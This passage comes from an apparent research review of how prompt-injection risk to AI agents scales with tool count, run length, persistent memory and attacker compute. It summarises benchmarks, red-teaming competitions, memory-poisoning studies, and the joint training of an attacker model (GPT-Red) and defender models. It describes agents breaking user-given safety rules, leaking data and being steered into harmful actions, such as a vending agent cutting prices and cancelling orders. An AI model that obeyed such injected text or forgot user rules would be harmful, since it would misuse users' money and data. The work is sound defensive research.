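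Once there are enough tools, the developer has little choice but to use a search function or a router. In one of Rai's tests, with ten tasks for each number of tools, an agent that saw every tool completed nine tasks with 42 tools and eight with 200. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fit in the model's context, and the agent completed none. An agent that searched for tools and wrote programs still completed nine.

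Longer tool lists also increase the number of tokens each security test uses. The agent that saw the full list processed about 16,000 tokens per task with 42 tools and 148,000 with 200. At those rates, a set of 3,000 test runs would go from 48 million tokens to 444 million, a ninefold increase for less than five times as many tools. In an earlier trial on ten other tasks, however, token use per task less than doubled, from 87,000 to 164,000. With so few tasks, one very long run can dominate the average, so neither trial establishes how token use grows.

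### Eight designs around one model

*Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, ran one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight agent architectures, meaning the software that handles planning, memory, tools and delegating work. Keeping the model fixed makes differences between the agents easier to interpret. The tests used 91 research questions and 14 kinds of attack. The paper counted a "security break" when, for example, the agent used a forbidden tool, obeyed someone without the authority to give instructions, or stored an attacker's instructions in its memory.

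The average break rate ranged from 29% for the LangGraph architecture to 51% for AutoGPT. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect the break rate even if the model stays the same. Architectures with access to more tools tended to have higher rates, but they also tended to allow more retries and to separate planning, memory and tool permissions less strictly, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the tools.

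The researchers also loosened one setting at a time, such as the range of tools, the number of retries or the isolation of running code. The success rate rose from 22% to 49% for attacks that abuse code execution, and from 18% to 46% for attacks through delegated work. It rose by less than ten percentage points for attacks that plant false material in the documents an agent retrieves or that manipulate its plan. These attacks depended more on what the agent remembered. In two of the agents, switching off lasting memory reduced successful attacks of these kinds by up to 35%.

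Some of Puppala and colleagues' figures conflict. They classify direct prompt injection as succeeding in at least 30% of runs on each of the eight architectures, but they also put its average success rate below 20%. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that loosening a setting helps some attacks much more than others.

A cleaner experiment would be feasible. Suppose one in ten of the office assistant's direct pairs gives a working attack. The ten-tool version would then have about 1.2 working pairs and the twenty-tool version 4.8, compared with 2.4 if growth were linear. In a single assistant, chance could easily hide the difference. Across ten different assistants, each tested at both sizes, the larger versions would have an expected total of 48 working pairs, compared with 24 under linear growth, and a tester could tell these apart. With 30 runs per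 pair, enough to catch 96% of attacks that work one time in ten, the experiment would take 18,000 runs, less than three times as many as Sakib and colleagues made. Using an adaptive attacker would take more work, because each of the 600 pairs would need its own search.

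## Measured effects of longer runs and stored state

Even if an agent's tools stay the same, longer runs give it more chances to fail. Suppose the office assistant has a chance p of doing something harmful at each exposed step, meaning a step where it reads outside content or could take a harmful action. If p is the same at every step regardless of what happened earlier, the chance of at least one failure in n exposed steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1%, that is about 1% for 10 steps, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

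This curve flattens as runs get longer, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the chance less than sevenfold. With a constant p, the expected number of failures is n × p, which grows linearly. It grows faster than that only if p itself rises as the run gets longer. If p were 0.001% at the first step, 0.002% at the second and so on, the expected number of failures would be 0.00055 over 10 steps and 0.0505 over 100, about 92 times as many.

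A tester can bound the failure rate of whole runs without knowing p. About 300 runs without a failure bound it at 1%, whether each run has 10 steps or 1,000. The total number of steps to test grows linearly with run length, from 3,000 to 300,000.

### When failure is eventually certain

The formula assumes that earlier steps don't affect later ones, which is unrealistic for an agent that keeps everything it reads in its context. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a related result without this assumption. Let the hazard h_k be the chance that the agent breaks a safety rule at its k-th opportunity, given everything that has happened so far and no earlier failure. If, for every k, h_k is at least some fixed number ε_k whatever has happened before, and the sum ε_1 + ε_2 + … grows without limit, the agent will eventually fail with probability 1.

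The agent gets through the k-th opportunity with probability at most 1 − ε_k, so it gets through the first n with probability at most (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2)…(1 − ε_n). Because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), this product is at most e^−(ε_1 + … + ε_n), which approaches zero as the sum grows without bound.

An agent may never fail even if every hazard is above zero. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to only 1, and the agent has a 29% chance of never failing. This is possible only if the hazards shrink quickly enough. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and the agent is certain to fail eventually.

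The result doesn't establish how soon the agent will fail. With a constant hazard of 0.1% per opportunity, the agent will eventually fail, but it has an even chance of getting through the first 693 opportunities. Shen and colleagues also stress that n counts opportunities to break the rule, not messages, so a long chat about architecture adds none. Because a constant hazard satisfies the theorem's condition, the theorem isn't evidence of superlinear growth.

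### Rules from earlier in the conversation

Their experiment is better evidence on that point, and it involves no attacker. In one of its 103 scenarios, the user asks an agent to delete a data file, with the rule that it must back up the file first. The two then exchange 84 messages on unrelated subjects before the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. Each scenario also has a version with a short history, and versions in which the user repeats the rule at the end. The figures below are the shares of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

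| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

Most of the models did much worse only when the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule. GPT-5.5 also broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the history was short and the user repeated the rule. The hazard at a single opportunity can therefore rise about twelvefold as a conversation gets longer, and superlinear growth requires a rising hazard. But the experiment compared only two history lengths, the longer about 6,000 tokens, so it can't show whether the hazard keeps rising or levels off.

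Shen and colleagues also tested a defence that saves each safety rule when the user states it, adds it to later requests where it applies, and uses program code to check tool calls against it before they run. With this defence, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. With Qwen3.5-4B, adding the saved rule to the request lowered the unsafe rate from 31.1% to 4.3%, and the check alone lowered it to 2.1%. A saved rule is as easy to repeat after a thousand messages as after ten, so this defence need not get harder as the history grows. However, the rules in the experiment were unusually easy to check because each required one action before another, such as a backup before a deletion.

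### Malicious text that the agent never reaches

A malicious text late in a run can also fail because the agent finishes before reaching it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often the later the text appeared, and the breakdown of the 20 runs at each position shows that early finishes were the reason.

| Position of the text | Agent finished before reaching it | Agent reached it but didn't obey | Agent obeyed |
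|---|---|---|---|
| 1st call | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 2nd call | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| 3rd call | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 4th call | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 5th call | 19 | 1 | 0 |

Among the runs that got far enough, the agent obeyed in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. There are too few runs to tell whether the model resists better later in a run. The tasks called for only three tools, so they did not include the fourth and fifth positions.

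Allowing the agent more turns made little difference either. With limits of three, five and seven turns, the success rates for text in the first output were 60%, 60% and 65%, and the rates for text in the second and third outputs were the same under every limit. An overview table in the paper gives 10% for the three-turn limit, but the detailed results and the abstract contradict it. A higher limit can't expose an agent to more text if the agent stops after two calls.

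Attacks at the first position succeeded in 12 of the 20 scenarios. Adding the second position raised the total to 14, and adding the third raised it to 15. A tester who wanted only one failure could stop after the first position, but finding the other three vulnerable scenarios meant testing all three positions, which tripled the number of runs.

These results don't mean that longer tasks are safer, because the attacker placed only one text in each run, and a task that required ten calls would make the agent read the later outputs too.

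### Longer conversations with an attacker

Two benchmarks vary how long an attacker can keep talking to an agent. In both, the attacker is usually a language model playing a user who wants the agent to break its rules, so the results are more about persuasion than about text hidden in an email.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and then ten. A turn is one message from the attacker and the agent's response. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

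| Type of failure | Scenarios | Unsafe runs, 4 turns | Unsafe runs, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors that build up over many steps | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Gradual change of goal | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 14 other types | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| All types | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% |

The overall increase is 11 unsafe runs. It is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.035), but an automated judge labelled the runs, and individual human annotators disagreed with it 22% of the time in a separate sample. On the scale −ln(1 − P), which has no ceiling, the increase is about 20% for all types together and 63% for small errors that build up. Both are well below the 150% increase in the number of turns allowed. Growth per turn may be faster than this suggests, because some conversations ended before the limit.

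Jia and colleagues also examined 170 unsafe runs from their main test, which limited runs to four turns. In 55% of them, the agent's first unsafe action came in the first two turns. A constant risk per turn would produce nearly the same figure, so this result doesn't show that the risk falls in later turns. On average, 47% of runs in the main test failed within four turns, and a constant risk that produced this failure rate would put about 58% of first failures in the first two turns.

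In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in conversations averaging 14.7 turns, and also cut the same scenarios off after one, four and eight turns. Four of the models show the range of unsafe rates.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
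| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Longer conversations produced more failures in every model, but each added turn mattered less for GPT-4o as conversations went on. The first turn added five percentage points to its failure rate, the next three added two each, the next four added 1.5 each, and later turns added less than one each on average. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose more evenly, although its figures are too small and rounded to support much of a conclusion.

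A curve can flatten even if the agent doesn't become safer during a conversation. Suppose the attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding on each turn in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The attacker succeeds in 10% of all scenarios on the first turn. The share with a first success on each later turn falls towards zero because fewer vulnerable scenarios remain, although the risk in each scenario never changes. The same effect could hide a rising risk in some scenarios.

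Asif and colleagues also plot the timing of 16 failures. None came in the first four turns, and it took until turn 11 for half to occur. This fits poorly with their larger set of results, where GPT-4o had reached half its final failure rate by the fourth turn. Sixteen cases are too few to outweigh those results.

Early refusals were often temporary. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of attacks, but it later took unsafe actions in 27% of those cases. That second figure was 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60% for Mistral Large 3. A tester who ends each attempt at the first refusal would record all these failures as passes. Attackers who couldn't see GPT-4o's replies succeeded half as often, so long conversations are dangerous partly because the replies help the attacker choose the next message.

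Stored state also added to the risk. In a text-only version of the benchmark, the agent had the same conversation and rules, but its actions didn't change anything that later turns depended on. Restoring those changes raised the unsafe rate of all 13 models, for example from 15% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 44% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. This compares having stored state with having none, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent goes from ten state variables to twenty.

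### Attacks that persist in memory

Memory lets a single malicious text affect later runs in which the attacker plays no part. An attacker might send an email saying that the user wants a copy of every invoice to go to an outside address. If the office assistant saves this as a preference, it may leak invoices for months after the email has left the assistant's context.

Text planted in one session can affect every later session. The number of pairs of a planting session and a later session grows roughly with the square of the number of sessions, from 45 pairs for ten sessions to 190 for twenty. This is an upper bound on the pairs in which the text has an effect, because the assistant may not save the text, may not retrieve it later, or may ignore it.

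In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks succeed. They arranged AgentDojo tasks into sequences of up to 35 sessions and gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna one of five memory systems. They added malicious text to one tool result in the first session. Later sessions each started with an empty context, so the text could affect them only through memory. The results below are for texts that another model had improved through practice runs against each memory system.

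| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the first session | Sequences with at least one later success | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 44% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 9% |

Even without the practice runs, the attack succeeded later in 15% to 46% of sequences. A tester who checks only the session where the agent reads the text can underestimate the danger. With Graphiti, that tester would have found a 4% success rate, although the same text caused harm later in 30% of sequences.

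Whether the quadratic count matters in practice depends on how long the effect lasts. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, covering several kinds of work, the share of tasks affected fell over time for four of the five memory systems. For the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15% for more than 30 sessions after the attack. Yang and colleagues link this to Letta's core memory, which Letta supplies in every session. At a steady 15%, one planted text would affect about 1.5 of the next 10 tasks and 9 of the next 60. If the effect ends after a fixed number of sessions, the harm from each planted text stops growing, and total harm grows only linearly with the number of sessions in which an attacker could plant one.

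Malicious entries can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did, and that record contains the same instruction. With A-MEM and the improved texts, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the malicious content retrieved at least one such copy. A user who deletes only the original entry may therefore leave the attack in place.

Other experiments confirm that planting false memories is often easy. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attack planted its target memory in 24 of 25 trials on both ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that 62% to 78% of malicious rules got into memory, depending on the model and the software around it, and the success rate in later sessions ranged from 31% to 93%. In *MemPoison* (2026), content from tools or other agents corrupted memory more often than content from the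 user did. This is a concern for the office assistant, which gets most of its information from tools.

### Whether a larger memory is more dangerous

An agent that has used its memory for a long time can be harder to attack than a new one. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with an average of 48 harmless sessions before the attack. This reduced the share of later tasks affected in every memory system, to between 0% and 5.3%. Letta had been among the most vulnerable, but none of its later tasks were affected. The malicious entry now had to compete with many legitimate ones for retrieval. The attack on Memora still succeeded on at least one later task in 45% of sequences, so a low rate per task left a substantial risk over the whole sequence.

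*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found a similar effect. When the memory already held correct, relevant entries, the share of attacks that got into GPT-4o-mini's memory fell to 25%. Retrieving more entries for each task had the opposite effect. In one setup, an agent that retrieved three entries accepted about 99% of malicious entries into memory but almost never acted on them. Attacks succeeded more often when it retrieved ten. Adding entries to memory can therefore lower the risk if the agent keeps retrieving the same number, but raise it if the agent retrieves more.

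Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, likewise found that agents that save and retrieve more freely are easier to attack. On average, their attacks planted malicious content in the memory of two existing agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, about 50% of the time, and the agents later retrieved it about 41% of the time. They identify four ways an agent comes to save something: it obeys an explicit instruction, follows a standing policy of saving useful information, summarises a conversation that has become too long, or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. Long runs make summaries more frequent, and an attacker can pad a document to trigger one while the malicious text is still in the context.

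Testing memory thoroughly takes much more work than testing single sessions. To plant a text in each of ten sessions in turn and follow it to the end, a tester has to run 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 sessions, even if saved copies of the memory let the tester skip the sessions before each planting. Twenty sessions require 210. The tester also has to choose the right later tasks. In one set of tests in *Hidden in Memory*, the whole attack succeeded 41% to 74% of the time when the later request was related to the false memory, but at most 1% of the time when it was not. A tester who planted the false preference about invoices and then asked only for help with the calendar would probably see nothing wrong.

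The defender can use a single check to screen everything the agent saves, no matter how many sessions follow. But Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection, which look for explicit instructions, miss false information that reads like an ordinary fact. For example, they could miss a false note that a supplier has new bank details.

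## Attackers and trained defences as both get more compute

The experiments on tools, run length and memory changed the agent's environment while the attacker and the language model stayed much the same. In practice, attackers also get better models and more computing time, and developers spend more on training their models to resist attacks. If the extra spending helps attackers more than defenders, an agent can become less safe without getting any new tools.

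### Equal spending can favour either side

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides in a conflict invest more, using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker while spending is low and the defender once it is high enough.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the office assistant has ten flaws. The attacker finds each flaw with probability q, and the defender, who searches equally hard, finds and fixes each one with the same probability. The attacker needs a flaw that the defender has missed. The probability that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is q(1 − q), so the chance that the attacker has at least one such flaw is 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10.

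| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a working attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% |

When neither side searches much, the attacker usually finds nothing. When both search thoroughly, the defender has usually fixed whatever the attacker finds.

A growing environment can undo the defender's progress. Suppose each side has a 99% chance of finding any given flaw, and then the assistant doubles in size, from ten flaws to twenty. If each side spreads the same effort over twice as much software, its chance of finding a given flaw falls to 90%, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 9.5% to 85%. The defender needs about 2.3 times the original effort to bring the attacker's chance of success back to 9.5%, whether or not the attacker also spends more effort. The effort the defender needs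 therefore grows slightly faster than the environment.

The example assumes that there are a limited number of flaws and that repairs last. Those assumptions are reasonable for the payment function but doubtful for a language model, because a model that has learned to resist one wording of an injection may still follow another. Whether more investment eventually favours the defender depends on how much a model learns from each attack it trains on.

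### What 272,000 attempts found

Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models that didn't change during the competition. They made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about one in 200 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about one in 12). The average participant made 585 attempts, so one persistent person could successfully attack even the strongest model, although a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

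For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The organisers removed only exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, so participants could reword a successful attack and have it counted again. The steady rise therefore doesn't show that the supply of vulnerabilities is endless. For several models, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found effective strategies and started reusing them.

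The linear growth doesn't contradict Böhme and Falk's finding that each new vulnerability in ordinary software takes much more effort than the last, because they counted distinct vulnerabilities and the competition counted successful attacks. Counting scenarios gives a better idea of how far the search got. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but they broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13, after about 12,000 attempts. A red team looking for one failure in Opus 4.5 would have found it early, but would still have had no proof after all those attempts that the other 24 scenarios were safe.

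Another test of Opus 4.5 also suggests that some targets withstand many more attempts than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

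Successful attacks often worked in other scenarios too. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who already has such an attack doesn't need to search twice as long when an agent takes on twice as many tasks. Reuse can also save the defender effort, because a defence that stops the whole family blocks those attacks in all 21 scenarios.

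Attacks also transferred from strong models to weaker ones, but rarely the other way. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had originally broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers can practise on open-weight models cheaply and without anyone noticing, but this seems to give them little that works against the most robust models. The sample of 44 attacks is small, though, and the transfer rates may be inflated because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another.

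The developers did not retrain their models during the competition, so it measured what attackers gain from more effort when the defender does not respond.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

An attacker can make more attempts or be more capable, and the effect of greater capability depends on the target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this effect with language models as both attackers and targets. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so the models would agree to attack, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four jailbreak methods. For each pair, they recorded how many of 50 harmful requests the target fulfilled within 25 attempts each.

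They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. To compare scores, they used the function logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap δ is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. For a typical target, the attack success rate (ASR) followed the curve logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

If attacker and target have equal scores, δ is zero and the formula for the curve gives an ASR of 31%. The ASR stays at 31% if both improve equally, but falls quickly if the target pulls ahead. Panfilov and colleagues used their curve to forecast how a human attacker would do against future models, assuming the human would score 89.8% on the exam.

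| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The forecast is encouraging for developers of the most capable models, but many agents run on weaker ones. A company might use a small, cheap model for its office assistant, while the attacker can use the best model available. According to the curve, an attacker that scores 85% would succeed 80% of the time against a target that scores 62%. Panfilov and colleagues similarly recommend retesting products already in use whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

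The curve has several limitations. The experiments involved users trying to jailbreak a chat model, so they provide little direct evidence about an outsider who hides text in an email. Exam scores are also a poor measure of safety training. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict, and Panfilov and colleagues think unusually heavy safety training may be the reason. Training could also explain part of the general trend, because the most capable targets were recent commercial models whose developers had probably done more to protect them.

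In the competition, capability only weakly predicted robustness. The correlation between models' scores on a difficult science exam and their attack success rates was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its capability does.

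Finally, the curve describes attackers that were not specifically trained to attack. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that it might not predict what a model trained to attack could do.

### Fixed and trained attackers against the same models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes tests with both fixed attacks and trained attackers. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, supplied the fixed attacks. It chose 1,804 that had worked on several models, and they cover 37 scenarios. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for the strongest model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

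Gray Swan also trains Shade, the automated attacker that makes 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade trains by attacking earlier Claude models on the same scenarios used in the test.

| Environment | Fixed attacks, chance of success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | 0.0% | not reported |
| Writing code | 0.3% | 31 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 4.1% | 2 of 14 |

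Fable 5.1 appeared safer when writing code than when using a computer through its screen under fixed attacks, but less safe under the trained attacker. The ranking of settings by vulnerability also varies between models. In the competition, which tested an older generation of models, calling tools was the most vulnerable setting overall, with an ASR of 4.8%. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's published rates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on where the attack took place.

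Much of Fable 5.1's trouble with code came from another safeguard. A classifier detects requests that look like hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the trained attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. All the successful attacks went through it, and none came from the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against misuse had therefore exposed the agent to a different kind of attack, and Anthropic is working on how the classifiers interact.

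This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other 95%. It answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and the most dangerous injections may be the most likely to look like hacking. The attacker had also practised on earlier Claude models, so its attacks may have been better suited to Opus 4.8 than to Fable 5.1.

Gray Swan then made a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same. For three models with extended thinking on, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

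| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.5%, 36 of 40 | 15.8%, 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |

The share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 rose 34-fold, although the model hadn't changed. This is good evidence that more training can help an attacker a lot. We can't calculate a growth rate from it, because it compares only two versions of the attacker and Anthropic doesn't state how much compute went into either. Anthropic also calls this a highly permissive stress test, because both versions trained on the same 40 scenarios they later attacked.

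The stronger attacker also changed the ranking of the models. Opus 5 looked more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but less safe than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 again came on a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But attacks on Opus 5 and the older Fable 5 also succeeded when those models answered the requests themselves.

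The last column adds probes, which inspect each tool result for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. They reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2% of attempts, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against the earlier attacker, probes reduced the number of scenarios in which Fable 5.1 failed from 31 to 18. Probes seem most useful when the attacker has few attempts or risks detection with each one.

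Anthropic got its best result by combining probes with a second classifier that checks the agent's tool calls before they run. In 110 scenarios involving a web browser, 29 of 1,100 attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without these safeguards, and none succeeded with them. Both safeguards would have to fail for an attack to work. However, the attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt to the two safeguards. The results for code show that a better attacker can change the outcome considerably.

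When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported an attack success rate of 2.0% on the fixed attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%. Adding scenarios raises the average success rate only if the new ones are easier to attack, so the increase isn't by itself evidence that risk grows with the size of the environment. If the original 28 scenarios had stayed at 2.0% and every scenario counted equally, the success rate in the nine new ones would have been about 13.5%.

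That would be a large difference. It might mean that models do worse in situations their developers haven't prepared for, or that the newer attacks were better. The September test was also the first to include the classifier that passes some requests to older models. Most importantly, the agent in each scenario did not gain any tools or stored state, so the comparison can't show how risk changes as one agent grows. It is still a reason to keep testing with new scenarios.

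These models are already partly out of date, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with a more capable version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A developer who switches to a new model has to repeat these tests even if the agent's tools stay the same.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

If a better attacker can expose so many failures, developers can use one to train their own models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied group of defending models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward.

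1. The training program chooses a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email. It also chooses a harmful goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red sees some of the context, typically the user's latest message and the original text. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the attack.
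3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that an outsider couldn't change. GPT-Red earns nothing for a rejected attack.
4. The program inserts the final attack into the task, and the defender carries on from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
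6. The program adjusts both models according to their rewards.

As the defenders learn to resist familiar attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones. The defenders' reward also depends on finishing the task, so they can't do well by ignoring every email.

In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared this method with training against an attacker that didn't learn. The defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker was learning too. Later versions of the attacker were also better against nearly all versions of the defender, so the attacker was gaining general skill instead of just keeping up with its current opponent. Having a variety of defenders was important because, with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

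### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

The method needs a huge number of realistic situations, and OpenAI gets most of them from the tasks it already uses to make its models more capable. Suppose one such task teaches a model to summarise a week's supplier invoices. To turn it into a security exercise, the training program pauses the task when the model opens an email and lets GPT-Red edit the email's text. The exercise also needs a harmful goal, such as a payment to the wrong account, and a way to check whether the payment happened. It reuses the original task's invoices, tools and test for a correct summary.

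When OpenAI trains its models to use a new kind of tool, it can turn the same training tasks into attacks on that tool, which could help a defender keep up as an agent gains tools. If each new task gets the same amount of security training, total security training grows linearly with the number of tasks.

Linear growth in training would be enough only if the model can generalise from what it practises. If it had to practise every pair of entry point and harmful action separately, doubling the office assistant's tools would quadruple the training it needs. It might need hardly any more training if it learned a general rule, such as never taking instructions from an email.

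OpenAI tested this by keeping some material out of the training of GPT-5.6, the model it used GPT-Red to protect. It held back the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, one set of tasks from each area such as web search, and the whole area of coding with agents. GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50% of attacks on the hardest of these tests and 89% on the easiest. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to unfamiliar situations, but a developer who gives an agent an unfamiliar kind of tool can't rely on training with other tools to protect it. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

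GPT-5.6 did better in scenarios based on the 2025 competition. GPT-Red, which could try attacks and revise them, succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts there. None of the human-written attacks from the competition worked, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports similar figures from an August update to the model's system card. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 2.9% to 3.8% of the time, depending on the version of the model, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red sent directly through chat.

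A rate below 4% per attempt can still be too high for an assistant that pays invoices. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because scenarios differ in difficulty. OpenAI's tests also left out the safeguards that surround the model in its products.

### How good the trained attacker is

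How informative these results are depends on the attacker's strength, and GPT-Red is very strong. In the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-5.5, the untrained model from which OpenAI built GPT-Red, did about as well as people when it could write only a single attack. It did better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. In another exercise, the two models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten ways. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

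GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 probably have similar general knowledge, so an exam score would not reflect most of the difference between them. Panfilov and colleagues thought their curve might not cover specialised attackers like GPT-Red. A target more capable than its attacker may be much less safe if the attacker is well trained.

OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a working agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

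Wallace and colleagues don't claim that GPT-Red is better than people in every way. People may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries, and a developer who relied on it entirely would have no evidence about those.

### Attacks that the training leaves out

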